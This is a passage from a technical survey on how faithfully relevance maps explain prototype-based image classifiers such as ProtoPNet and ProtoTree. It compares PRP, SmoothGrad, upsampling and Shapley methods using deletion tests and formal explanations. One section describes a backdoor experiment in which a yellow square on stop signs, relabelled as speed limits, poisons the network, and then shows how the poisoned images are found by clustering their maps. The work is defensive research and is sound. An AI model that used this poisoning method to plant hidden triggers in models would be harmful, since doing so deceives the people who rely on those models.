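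In Gibaru and Nyiri's blurring test on VGG-16, the positive-only rule far outperformed the basic rule. But according to Zheng and colleagues, a rule can pass such a test while ignoring the upper layers, because pixels with high relevance feed many active neurons and removing them disrupts almost any output. The positive-only rule's success in a blurring test therefore doesn't show that its maps distinguish one prototype from another.

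Zheng and colleagues recommend using the maps differently, by rescaling a map to the range of ordinary pixels, feeding it back into the network, and measuring how much the evidence for the decision changes. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, decisions that survived this step were more often correct. The same procedure could test whether a prototype still matches when the network receives only the pixels in its PRP map, although a network may respond unpredictably to an image made of relevance values.

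Transformer backbones need other rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that the αβ rule assumes positive activations and that violating this assumption can reverse the sign of all the relevance in the layers below. Transformer features can be positive or negative, so PRP's rule for convolutions is not safe to use on them. Layer normalisation, which transformers use in place of batch normalisation, computes its mean and standard deviation from the current features, so it cannot be merged into fixed weights. It becomes linear if one holds the standard deviation constant, as with the patch's length in cosine similarity.

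The attention layers also need a propagation rule, such as AttnLRP or CP-LRP. In the comparison by You and colleagues, neither was consistently better. Both allow negative relevance, so the theorem about non-negative matrices does not apply to them directly. Finding out whether two prototypes that match the same transformer patch get different maps would still require the same test as in ProtoPNet.

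## Tests of whether the maps are faithful

A relevance map is faithful if the pixels it marks are the ones that produced the score. Nobody knows the correct map for a real photograph, so researchers test maps indirectly. They either add a conspicuous feature to the training data and look for it in the maps, or change the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how the score changes.

On prototype networks, most of these tests compare PRP with the upsampled heatmap, and some include SmoothGrad. PRP usually does best, but fine-grained maps have an advantage on some of the tests for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

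### A yellow square on the stop signs

Gautam and colleagues built a dataset with a known shortcut, a yellow square pasted onto training stop signs. The images came from LISA, a collection of traffic signs filmed from a moving car, whose 47 sign types they merged into five classes. They trained one ProtoPNet with the square on every stop sign and another with it on half of them, then tested both on stop signs with and without the square. The first results appeared in 2021, and the accuracies below are from the 2023 journal version.

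| Network | Accuracy on marked stop signs | Accuracy on clean stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Square on all training stop signs | 100% | 6.5% |
| – after removing prototypes 6 and 8 | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| – after retraining the last layer | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| Square on half of the training stop signs | 100% | 94.6% |
| – after removing prototypes 4 and 9 | 100% | 93.0% |
| – after retraining the last layer | 100% | 94.5% |

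The network whose training stop signs all had the square clearly relied on it, since it recognised only 6.5% of clean stop signs. None of the upsampled heatmaps for its ten stop-sign prototypes clearly marked the square, though prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. Removing both seemed to correct the network, because accuracy on marked signs fell to 21.6%, but retraining the last layer raised it back to 88.8%. Retraining changes only the weights of the prototypes, so the remaining eight must also have responded to the square.

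Gautam and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps are misleading. The heatmaps were right in one respect, because accuracy on marked signs fell only when prototype 6 or 8 was among those removed. But it was a mistake to assume that the other eight prototypes did not respond to the square. Removing prototypes singly or in pairs encouraged the same mistake, because a prototype that responds to the square can seem harmless as long as a stronger one that also responds to it remains.

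In the other network, removing the two suspected prototypes did not reduce dependence on the square. The gap in accuracy between marked and clean signs was 5.4 points at first, 7.0 after the removal and 5.5 after retraining. Accuracy on marked signs alone is uninformative here, because this network recognised most stop signs without the square and could score 100% on marked signs whether or not the square still mattered.

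By contrast, PRP maps of the same network gave relevance to the square on a marked test image for all ten stop-sign prototypes, and strongly for seven of them. This would explain why removing two prototypes achieved nothing.

However, the positive-only rule in PRP's backbone might mark a bright square on a plain sign regardless of what the prototype had learned. One could test this by pasting the square onto images and running PRP on a network trained without it. If PRP still marked the square, its appearance in all ten maps would be little evidence that the prototypes had learned it. The published experiments do not include this control, so the accuracies after retraining are better evidence than the maps that the square influenced many prototypes.

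### The horse watermark and the backdoor

About 15–20% of the horse images in PASCAL VOC 2007 carry a watermark, which is an unintended shortcut. For one test photograph, PRP maps of the four best-matching horse prototypes marked the horse, its rider, the grass and the watermark. Gautam and colleagues then sorted the horse prototypes by eye into groups for the mouth, the legs, the rider, the watermark and the background.

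An earlier LRP study found that a different classifier used the same watermark, which makes this result plausible. But the evidence here is only visual, and Gautam and colleagues did not measure how the class score changes when the watermark is missing. They also treated the background group as insignificant, although grass can be as much of a shortcut as a watermark if most of the horses stand on it.

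Gautam and colleagues' backdoor experiment provides stronger evidence. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger to training images and changes their labels, so that the trained network misclassifies any image with the trigger. Gautam and colleagues put a yellow square on 15% of the training stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. The trained network classified 96.0% of clean stop signs correctly, but only 1.0% of those with the square.

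According to the upsampled heatmaps, only one of the ten speed-limit prototypes had learned the square. Removing that prototype raised the accuracy on stop signs marked with the square to just 6.5%, and retraining the last layer then lowered it to 2.5%. PRP maps highlighted the square for almost all the speed-limit prototypes, which fits the backdoor's survival much better.

### Sorting training images by their maps

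Since removing prototypes did not work, Gautam and colleagues tried to find the marked images so they could remove those instead. Each training image has ten PRP maps, one for each prototype of its class. They shrank the maps to 80 × 80 pixels and divided the images into two groups with multi-view clustering algorithms, using the ten maps as different views of each image.

For comparison, they used SpRAy, a method from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* that clusters images using one relevance map per image. They ran it once on ordinary LRP maps of the class score and once on the ten PRP maps joined. The table gives F1 scores from the journal version. An F1 score is high when a cluster contains most of the marked images and few clean ones, and 1 is perfect. CoMVC is a neural clustering method, and Co-Reg groups images by a graph of their similarities.

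| Training data | SpRAy on LRP maps | SpRAy on PRP maps | CoMVC on PRP maps | Co-Reg on PRP maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on half of the stop signs | 0.68 ± 0.01 | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Square on a fifth of the stop signs | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.28 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Backdoor | 0.21 ± 0.24 | 0.30 ± 0.15 | 0.76 ± 0.06 | 0.98 |

The F1 score of 0.68 in the first row is no better than not sorting at all, because if half the images have the square, putting every image into one cluster already gives 0.67. In an example from the 2021 preprint by Gautam and colleagues, SpRAy used the maps of a single prototype and put all 696 marked images into one cluster, along with 643 of the 696 clean ones.

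On the backdoor data in the preprint, SpRAy had an F1 score of 0.91 with ordinary LRP maps and 0.02 with PRP maps. Three of the five multi-view methods scored 0.57, 0.60 and 0.76, while Co-Reg and another graph-based method both scored 0.98. Gautam and colleagues attribute the difference between LRP and PRP to negative relevance. A marked stop sign with the label "speed limit" still contains evidence for "stop". This evidence counts against the label, so it appears as negative relevance in an LRP map of the class score, whereas PRP maps contain no negative relevance.

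The explanation is reasonable, but later figures don't support the result. The table in the journal version has a mean of 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.24, although the text beside it still gives the earlier value of 0.91. That is almost three standard deviations above the new mean, so it was probably a lucky run.

The CoMVC result for the backdoor data also needs caution. The journal version gives an accuracy of 66.85% along with the F1 score of 0.76. The preprint's figures imply that at most a fifth of the clustered images had the backdoor, which would limit the F1 score to about 0.55 at that accuracy. At least one of the figures must be wrong or describe something else.

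Co-Reg's high scores show that the ten maps together reveal whether an image has the square. The maps could do this without being faithful, since the square is also visible in the original photographs, and the table has no results for clustering those photographs or the upsampled heatmaps. The Co-Reg and SpRAy results differ in both the algorithm and the maps used, so only the two SpRAy columns isolate the effect of the maps. In those columns, PRP matches LRP in one row and scores somewhat higher in the others.

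Gautam and colleagues suggest deleting the marked images and retraining the network. They report no results beyond the clustering, so they do not show how much this would improve the network.

### Adding pixels to a random image

Gautam and colleagues also tested each map's ranking of the pixels. They started from a random image, copied in the pixels of a real stop sign from most to least relevant, and recorded the similarity score along the way. A good ranking should make the score rise quickly.

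The test used 50 stop signs, first without the yellow square and then with it, and averaged the curves over all stop-sign prototypes. In both cases the score rose faster in PRP's order than in the order of the upsampled heatmaps. The preprint reports the same result for the class score. The results are curves without summary numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with other studies.

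In the network trained with the square on half of its stop signs, two of the ten prototypes, numbers 6 and 8, had high similarity scores before the test added any real pixels. (The prototypes removed from the other network happened to have the same numbers.) Gautam and colleagues concluded that these two had learned nothing specific and left them out when they grouped the prototypes by eye.

ProtoPNet is not trained on random images, so nothing in its training requires a prototype to be far from random noise. A high similarity score on an unnatural image therefore does not mean that the image contains the prototype's feature.

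Such prototypes also distort the average. Suppose one prototype scores 5.0 on noise and 5.5 on the complete stop sign, while another rises from 1.0 to 5.5. The first can gain only 0.5 however good the ranking is, and the second can gain 4.5, so in a plain average the second has nine times as much influence on the comparison. Dividing each curve by the prototype's possible gain would give both equal weight, but a possible gain close to zero would make the result very noisy.

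The similarity score is also the largest value in the similarity map. As the stop sign gradually appears in the noise, the best match may be at a different position from the one PRP explained. The score could then rise for a reason that the PRP map doesn't show.

### Deleting two per cent of the pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues avoided this last problem in their deletion test by always measuring similarity at the original best position, even if another position scored higher after the deletion. They blackened the highest-ranked pixels and divided the new similarity by the original one. A ratio of 1 means the deleted pixels did not affect the similarity, and a ratio near 0 means the match depended almost entirely on them. The final score is the average ratio as the deleted area grows from 0 to 2% of the image in steps of 0.1%.

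The 2% limit keeps the blacked-out areas small, because a network may respond unpredictably to an image with large ones. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one cell in ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 grid.

The networks were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, trained on CUB-200-2011 and on Stanford Cars, a collection of 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. The bird photographs for ProtoPNet were cropped to the bird. For SmoothGrad, the gradient was averaged over ten noisy copies of each image and multiplied by the image. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the study, adds a baseline that ranks the pixels at random. In each cell below, the first number is for the photographs that supplied the prototypes and the second is for matching patches in test images. Lower numbers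 are better.

| Network and data | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), birds | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
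| ProtoTree (ResNet50), cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

Upsampling scored worst of the three methods in every comparison. For ProtoTree's prototypes, it was barely better than a random ranking. PRP was best except on the VGG19 backbone, where SmoothGrad was slightly ahead. The differences between methods were smaller on the cropped bird images, probably because a map is more likely to land on the bird when the bird fills the picture.

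The scores vary a lot between images. For matching patches in bird images, using ProtoPNet with ResNet50, upsampling averaged 0.71 and PRP averaged 0.61, both with a standard deviation of 0.28. The difference in averages is therefore a poor guide to which map is better for a particular photograph.

SmoothGrad's good scores on the prototypes' own photographs are surprising, because its noisy gradients tend to cancel around a perfect match. Ten noisy copies are too few for the gradients to cancel completely. If the gradients were independent and equally long, their average would still be about a third as long as each one. The deletion test uses only the ranking of the pixels, so a map with small values can score as well as one with large values. Testing with more copies would show how much of the ranking stays the same.

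SmoothGrad is also a little faster. With ten noisy copies of the image, it took about 70% as long as PRP on the graphics card Xu-Darme and colleagues used. Gautam and colleagues measured 0.71 seconds for a PRP map and 0.001 seconds for an upsampled heatmap. The difference rarely matters for a single image, but it adds up for a network with 2,000 prototypes.

### How the similarity function changes the scores

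The deletion scores are much lower for ProtoPNet's prototypes than for its test patches or for ProtoTree's prototypes. Neither difference is necessarily due to the maps, because the scores depend on the shape of the similarity function as well as on which pixels the test removes.

A prototype's own photograph starts at a squared distance of zero from the prototype, where ProtoPNet's similarity falls most steeply as the squared distance grows. Raising the squared distance by 0.01 halves the similarity, from 9.21 to about 4.6. For a test patch that starts at a squared distance of 0.10, the same increase lowers the similarity by only about 4%, from 2.40 to 2.31. Even a poor map can therefore do well when tested on ProtoPNet's prototypes.

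For ProtoTree, Xu-Darme and colleagues use the function exp(−d²), which halves when the squared distance from a perfect match reaches 0.69. This is about 70 times the squared distance at which ProtoPNet's function halves. ProtoPNet's function falls to a fifth of its starting value at a squared distance of 0.19, and ProtoTree's does so at 1.61.

When they extended the test to 10% of the image, the ratio for prototypes fell below 0.2 before 2% of the pixels were removed for ProtoPNet with ResNet50, but only at around 7% for ProtoTree. They take this as a sign that ProtoTree's prototypes have a larger effective receptive field, perhaps because all classes share them. However, the two networks' different similarity functions could produce such a difference even if the receptive fields were the same. The latent distances may also have different scales in the two networks, so comparing the change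 in distance, suitably scaled, would be safer than comparing the ratios.

Comparing ProtoPNet across backbones avoids this problem. With VGG19, the ratio also didn't fall below 0.2 until around 7%, although the similarity function was the same as with ResNet50. Seven percent of the image is a square of about 59 × 59 pixels, far smaller than the part of the image that could in theory influence the patch.

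### Unnatural images and scattered pixels

The random baseline shows how much deletion by itself lowers the similarity. Removing randomly chosen pixels, up to 2% of a car photograph, reduced the average ratio for ProtoPNet's prototypes to 0.60. Random selection is unlikely to have found the important pixels, so the similarity probably drops because the small black specks create edges unlike those in the backbone's training images.

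PRP and SmoothGrad maps are fine-grained, so the pixels they rank highest can be scattered, whereas the highest-ranked pixels in an upsampled heatmap form one or more smooth blobs. Some of PRP's advantage over upsampling could therefore come from the pattern of the deleted pixels rather than their location. Xu-Darme and colleagues smooth the maps with a 5 × 5 filter, which reduces the scatter but does not make the patterns equal. A fairer comparison would delete whole squares of the same size for every method.

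For ProtoTree, the random baseline had almost no effect (0.99), yet PRP reached 0.65 on the test patches of birds, so scattered specks alone cannot explain PRP's result. The ProtoTree rows are therefore the study's most convincing evidence that PRP locates influential pixels better than upsampling does.

Deletion tests that colour pixels black are unreliable for dark objects. If a prototype matches a crow's plumage, blackening those pixels barely changes the image, so a correct map would appear unfaithful. PRP's rule for pixels can give relevance to dark areas, but this test cannot confirm that the relevance is correct.

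Blurring alters an image less than blackening because it keeps the average colours. Gibaru and Nyiri's VGG-16 test blurs squares of 16 × 16 pixels, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most. Both curves start from the same photograph and end with the same fully blurred one, so subtracting the area under one from the area under the other largely cancels the effect of damage that does not depend on the order.

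The study also measures how strongly the maps for an image's two most likely classes correlate, which can reveal maps that ignore the class. A deletion test could check whether PRP maps similarly ignore the prototype by removing pixels in the order given by a different prototype's map. If the original prototype's similarity falls as fast as it does with its own map, a low deletion score is not evidence that the map is specific to that prototype.

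### A background bias that mostly disappears

Heatmaps can also make a network look biased when it isn't. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the hand-drawn outlines of the birds in CUB-200-2011 to measure how often a prototype seems to respond to the background. They took the top 2% of pixels from each map and called a patch irrelevant if less than 5% of those pixels lay on the bird. The table, which uses results from the shorter version of the study, gives the percentage of irrelevant prototypes before the slash and of irrelevant test patches after it.

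| Network | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19) | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.3% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50) | 2.1% / 8.8% | 0.9% / 6.1% | 1.4% / 8.0% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50) | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

More than half of ProtoTree's test patches seem to show branches, sky or water when upsampling is used, but 0.5% do with PRP, and only one prototype lies on the background. A user who trusted the upsampled heatmaps might have discarded a network that was relying on features of the birds.

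This seems to be the opposite of the stop-sign result, where PRP revealed a bias that did not show in the heatmaps. Both could have the same cause, since a heatmap that misplaces the match can hide a real shortcut or make the model appear to use one when it doesn't.

The measure is lenient, because a patch with 6% of its pixels on the bird counts as relevant. It also favours any method that tends to mark conspicuous objects. A positive-only map could highlight the bird because it has more edges and contrast than the sky, even if the network had used the sky. The deletion test is evidence against this, since the pixels PRP highlighted also had the strongest effect on ProtoTree's similarity. Together the two tests make it likely that most of the apparent background bias came from upsampling.

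With VGG19, PRP still placed 10.0% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 16.6% of the test patches off the bird. Those photographs were cropped to the bird, so they contained less background. Xu-Darme and colleagues interpret this as a sign that prototype networks are sensitive to the choice of backbone. PRP and SmoothGrad roughly agree on these figures, which makes an error in one propagation rule a less likely explanation.

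### Shapley values for the distance

A different approach is to list the properties that any faithful map should have and check whether a method guarantees them. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies six axioms. Three of them matter most for the upsampled heatmap:

- Completeness: the relevance of all pixels adds up to the difference between the score and its value for a reference image.
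- Dummy: a pixel that cannot affect the score receives no relevance.
- Sensitivity: a pixel whose change alters the score receives some relevance.

They show that upsampling violates all three axioms. Their example for the dummy axiom is a network with two convolutional layers, each with a 3 × 3 kernel whose only non-zero weight is in the top left corner. Each layer therefore moves the signal towards the bottom right. If only the top left pixel of a 3 × 3 image is bright, the second layer, which has a stride of 2, outputs a 2 × 2 grid active only in the bottom right corner. The upsampled heatmap then marks the bottom right of the image, although the signal came entirely from the top left.

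This network is artificial, and trained backbones rarely shift everything in one direction. But the example proves that the cause of a latent patch is not guaranteed to be at the patch's position.

ProtoPFaith computes Shapley values for the pixels, with a neutral image as the reference. An exact calculation is impossible for an image with about 50,000 pixels, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation called DASP, which treats the missing pixels as random quantities and passes their mean and variance through the network.

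ProtoPFaith explains the smallest squared distance instead of ProtoPNet's similarity. Wolf and colleagues think the logarithm breaks the link between distances and class scores, so they remove it, which makes the class scores weighted sums of the distances. This step is not strictly necessary, because Shapley values of the logarithmic similarity would satisfy the same axioms, and a class score is already a weighted sum of those similarities. Removing the logarithm also changes the classifier, so the maps explain a modified ProtoPNet.

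Unlike a gradient, a Shapley map does not become blank at a perfect match. If a neutral reference image has a squared distance of 0.8 from a prototype, and the photograph that supplied the prototype has a distance of zero, the pixels' values for that photograph add up to −0.8 and show how each pixel contributed to the reduction. However, as with Deep SHAP, the map depends on the choice of reference image.

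Wolf and colleagues tested the maps on birds, dogs and chest X-rays with five backbones. They scored the maps by the area over the perturbation curve, which measures how much the output changes as the most relevant pixels are removed. ProtoPFaith's maps scored more than 1,000 times as high as ProtoPNet's heatmaps in every experiment.

The ratio depends as much on the heatmaps' score as on ProtoPFaith's, so if the heatmaps score close to zero, even a modest improvement makes it enormous. In the deletion test by Xu-Darme and colleagues, upsampling was clearly better than random on ProtoPNet, which is hard to reconcile with a thousandfold deficit unless the two tests measure quite different things. They differ partly because they track different quantities, and the logarithmic similarity is much more sensitive to small distances than the plain distance is. A test that replaces pixels with the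 neutral value used for the Shapley values would also favour ProtoPFaith.

The main comparison is between ProtoPFaith and upsampling, so it does not rank ProtoPFaith against PRP. PRP would fail if judged by the axioms alone, because Wolf and colleagues require two networks with identical outputs to have identical maps, and LRP rules do not guarantee this. But PRP explains the logarithmic similarity that ProtoPNet uses, and it does so without retraining or a neutral image. Running both methods through the same deletion test would be more informative than either argument.

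### Changing the image outside the box

ProtoPNet shows its user a box around the matched region. If the match depended only on what is inside the box, changing the rest of the image would have no effect. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) bases a test on this idea.

For each test image of CUB-200-2011, they select the prototype with the highest similarity score and draw the smallest box around all pixels above the 90th percentile of the upsampled map. They then search for a small change to the pixels outside the box that lowers the score as much as possible. The search repeatedly follows the gradient and limits the size of the change, a standard way to build adversarial examples. Four measures describe the result:

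- The location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where the overlap is their shared area divided by their combined area.
- The activation change is the relative drop in the similarity score.
- The rank change counts how many more prototypes of other classes now score higher than the selected one.
- The accuracy change is the loss in classification accuracy.

If a 60 × 60 pixel box moves sideways by 30 pixels, the old and new boxes share 1,800 of the 5,400 pixels they cover together, so the location change is 0.67. In one bird photograph from the study, changes outside the box reduced the prototype's activation by 75%.

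The benchmark measures how much the pixels outside the box could affect the match in the worst case. An adversarial change can exploit weak connections that contribute almost nothing in the original photograph. A box could therefore contain nearly all the pixels that produced the match and still score poorly. The same would be true of a region cut from a PRP map, since no map can prevent distant pixels from influencing the patch. So the benchmark is better suited to comparing networks than maps.

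Sacha and colleagues also use the idea to improve the networks. During training, they pass each image through the network twice, once complete and once with everything outside the prototype's active region masked. They penalize differences between the two similarity maps, which trains the network to rely on the region the heatmap highlights. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. This training makes the simple heatmap more trustworthy by changing the network, whereas PRP leaves the network unchanged and follows its wider connections.

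*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) cites the benchmark as evidence that background changes can alter an activation map and suggests pooling inside the backbone as the most likely cause.

### Later use of PRP

Newer work has relied on the 2023 comparisons more often than it has repeated them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses PRP to display its prototypes, partly because of Xu-Darme and colleagues' results. Using PRP is reasonable given the deletion scores, but it adds no new evidence that the maps are faithful. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to test PRP against SmoothGrad, ProtoPFaith and upsampling on the same prototype network.

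The existing results also cover only convolutional backbones and networks that compare patches by Euclidean distance. ProtoTree and ProtoPNet gave very different scores with the same ResNet50 architecture, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for networks that use cosine similarity or a vision transformer.

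## What a map of the matched region leaves unexplained

Even if a map marks exactly the pixels that produced a prototype's similarity score, the user does not know whether the patch matched by colour, shape or texture, or whether the matches shown are enough to determine the class. A match that seems to be about a beak may also depend on the rest of the bird.

### Matches that people cannot see

ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested both directions with networks trained on the CUB-200-2011 bird dataset.

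The experiment started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. A 40-step search then adjusted the pixels to raise the similarity at some other position and lower it at the original one. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people do not notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had on the head, and the network still predicted the right species.

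A faithful map of the altered photograph would mark the stomach, because those pixels produced the score, but the user would find nothing there that looks like a head.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified images and tried to move each image's five best-matching prototypes. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the images with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the training images, reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, respectively. It also reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

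Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment used JPEG compression, which, unlike such noise, can arise by accident. They picked half of the 200 species at random and saved those species' training images at 20% quality. This might happen in practice if the images came from two sources. They then compared the similarity scores of test images from those species with and without compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but in the examples shown, the scores fell sharply without compression and different prototypes scored highest.

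| Backbone | Accuracy, test images compressed as in training | Accuracy, original test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Images of the other species are identical in both test sets, so the whole drop comes from the compressed species. With ResNet-18, their accuracy must have fallen by about 70 percentage points, evidently because the network had learned to recognise compression.

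Compression artefacts are a harder shortcut to find than the yellow square on the stop signs. The square occupied its own area of the image, so a fine-grained map could point to it. The artefacts cover the whole photograph, so a map that marks a bird's head also marks the artefacts on it and can't show which of the two the network used.

Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, largely removed the problem. Networks trained this way reached 76.3% accuracy on the original test images with ResNet-18 and 77.7% with ResNet-34, close to that of networks trained without compression. However, this remedy requires knowing about the artefact in advance.

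### Naming the colour, shape or texture

A network does not have to see as people do if its users know what it responds to. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measure how much five visual characteristics contribute to a match. They make five altered copies of each image:

- For contrast, they blend the image with a uniform grey.
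- For saturation, they blend it with its own black-and-white version.
- For hue, they shift all the colours, which might turn a blue bird purple.
- For shape, they bend the image along a sine wave.
- For texture, they apply a filter that smooths fine detail.

The importance of a characteristic is the original image's similarity to the prototype minus the altered copy's similarity, both measured at the same latent position. If a match scores 4.0 and shifting the hue lowers the score to 2.5, hue has an importance of 1.5. Nauta and colleagues set the strengths of the five alterations so that each moves the latent patches equally far on average. Without this step, a strong blur and a weak colour shift would make texture seem more important than colour.

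They also compute a general importance for each prototype by averaging over the training images, weighting each image by its similarity to the prototype. Suppose shifting the hue lowers the similarity by 1.5 in an image that starts at 4.0 and by 0.1 in an image that starts at 0.5. The plain average is 0.8, but the weighted average is 1.34, because the second image barely contains the prototype's feature and so gets little weight.

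Some results contradict what a prototype's picture suggests. One prototype shows a webbed foot, but hue mattered most and shape very little. The most similar test images from other species had red feet without webbing. Another prototype shows a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its closest matches included black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye. In a third case, a patch from a spotted catbird matched a patch of a different colour because of its dotted texture. These are selected examples, but the matching photographs help check the scores.

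A location map would not have helped in any of these cases, because the network was responding to the foot or the eye as expected. The importance scores are limited too, because Nauta and colleagues alter the whole image, so a high score for hue could partly reflect the colour of the background. Altering only the pixels that a PRP map marks would combine the two kinds of explanation.

The five characteristics also overlap, since smoothing away texture can soften an outline. Cues that are not on the list go undetected. Adding compression as a sixth alteration would probably have exposed the shortcut in Hoffmann and colleagues' networks, but someone would have had to think of testing for it.

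Human feedback on the maps does not show which visual property a prototype responds to. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate heatmaps from 1 to 5, mainly by how well the highlighted area overlapped the bird. They trained a model to predict these ratings, used it to move or replace poorly rated prototypes, and retrained the network. This can move a prototype from the background to the bird, but the ratings don't show whether the prototype responds to the bird's colour or its shape.

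### When the displayed matches do not settle the class

ProtoPNet usually shows its user a fixed number of the strongest matches. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show with an invented example that these matches may be compatible with more than one class. A network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

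| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image A scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. Its strongest match is the royal beak, with a score of 8. Image B has the same strongest match and score, but the network predicts an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115. Even a perfect map of the royal beak would not explain why the predictions differ.

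Soria and colleagues designed abductive latent explanations to fill this gap. Each explanation is a set of similarities that guarantees a class. Earlier guarantees of this kind used sets of pixels, which take a lot of computation to find and are hard to read.

The simplest method lists the similarity scores from the highest down. Every score not yet listed must lie between zero and the lowest listed score. With only the royal beak listed, the other four scores in image A could be anything up to 8, so the predicted class could still be emperor penguin. Listing the neck patch, which scores 3, limits the remaining three scores to at most 3. In the worst case for the prediction, the emperor beak and the belly both score 3 and the royal crest scores 0. The emperor class then gets 81 and the royal class 95, so the two listed scores guarantee the prediction.

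This explanation also shows that the best evidence for an emperor penguin was weak. A display of the matches that support the predicted class would omit that fact.

### Bounds from distances

Listing scores ignores the geometry of the latent space. As with cosines, the triangle inequality lets a patch's distance to one prototype limit its distance to any other:

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

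The triangle inequality holds for distances but not for the squared distances that ProtoPNet uses, so we apply it to their square roots. In the running example, the squared distance is 0.10 from z to p and 0.64 from p to q, so the distances are 0.316 and 0.8. The distance from z to q must therefore lie between 0.484 and 1.116. Squaring these limits gives a range of 0.234 to 1.246 for the squared distance, which is actually 0.58.

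Adding the squared distances directly would give an upper limit of 0.74, which is too low. The patch (1.0, 0.1, 0.2) also has a squared distance of 0.10 to p, but its squared distance to q is 0.90.

ProtoPNet's formula converts the correct range to similarities between 0.59 and 1.66. A user who knows only that z has a similarity of 2.40 to p can therefore rule out an equally good match with q at that position. This range does not apply to the other 48 positions in the grid, where q might match better. A guarantee has to cover every position, so these explanations consist of many patch-prototype pairs.

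Knowing the distances to two prototypes narrows the range further, because the patch must lie where two spheres intersect. Soria and colleagues enclose this intersection in a smaller sphere and repeat the step for each new prototype. The distance to p alone restricts z to a sphere of radius 0.316, and adding the distance to q restricts it to one of radius 0.3.

To test whether a set of pairs is sufficient, the algorithm compares the predicted class with each rival. In each comparison, it gives every prototype the value within its limits that most favours the rival. If the predicted class wins every comparison, the set guarantees the prediction. The algorithm then tries to remove pairs one at a time and stops when removing any remaining pair would break the guarantee.

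The resulting explanations are long. Correctly classified bird photographs needed 217 of the highest scores on average, or 671 pairs with the triangle inequality. Incorrectly classified ones needed 352 scores, or all 98,000 possible pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

They also conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, with ten prototypes each, are misleading. This is convincing for the birds, but on Stanford Cars, correctly classified images needed 12.3 scores on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them.

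The method also overstates how much information is needed. Its worst case sets each score separately, and there may be no real image that produces that combination. A smaller set could therefore be sufficient in practice even if the algorithm cannot prove it.

### Explanation sizes with other similarity measures

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that do not use ProtoPNet's plain distance. For cosine similarity, they replaced the spheres with circular caps on the surface of a sphere. Some networks divide each distance by a width specific to the prototype, so multiplying by that width recovers an ordinary distance.

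The limit is simpler for PIP-Net, because its softmax makes the similarities at each position add up to 1. If one prototype has a similarity of 0.9 at a position, the others together have at most 0.1. ProtoPool uses a focal similarity, which subtracts the average of a similarity map from its maximum. The upper limit for this score is the highest possible maximum minus the lowest possible average.

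The table gives the average size of the explanations on photographs of flowers and birds. For pairs, it shows the tested method that gave the shortest explanations.

| Network | Similarity | Highest scores, flowers | Pairs, flowers | Highest scores, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Distance | 199 | 675 | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | Distance divided by width | 257 | 931 | 95 |
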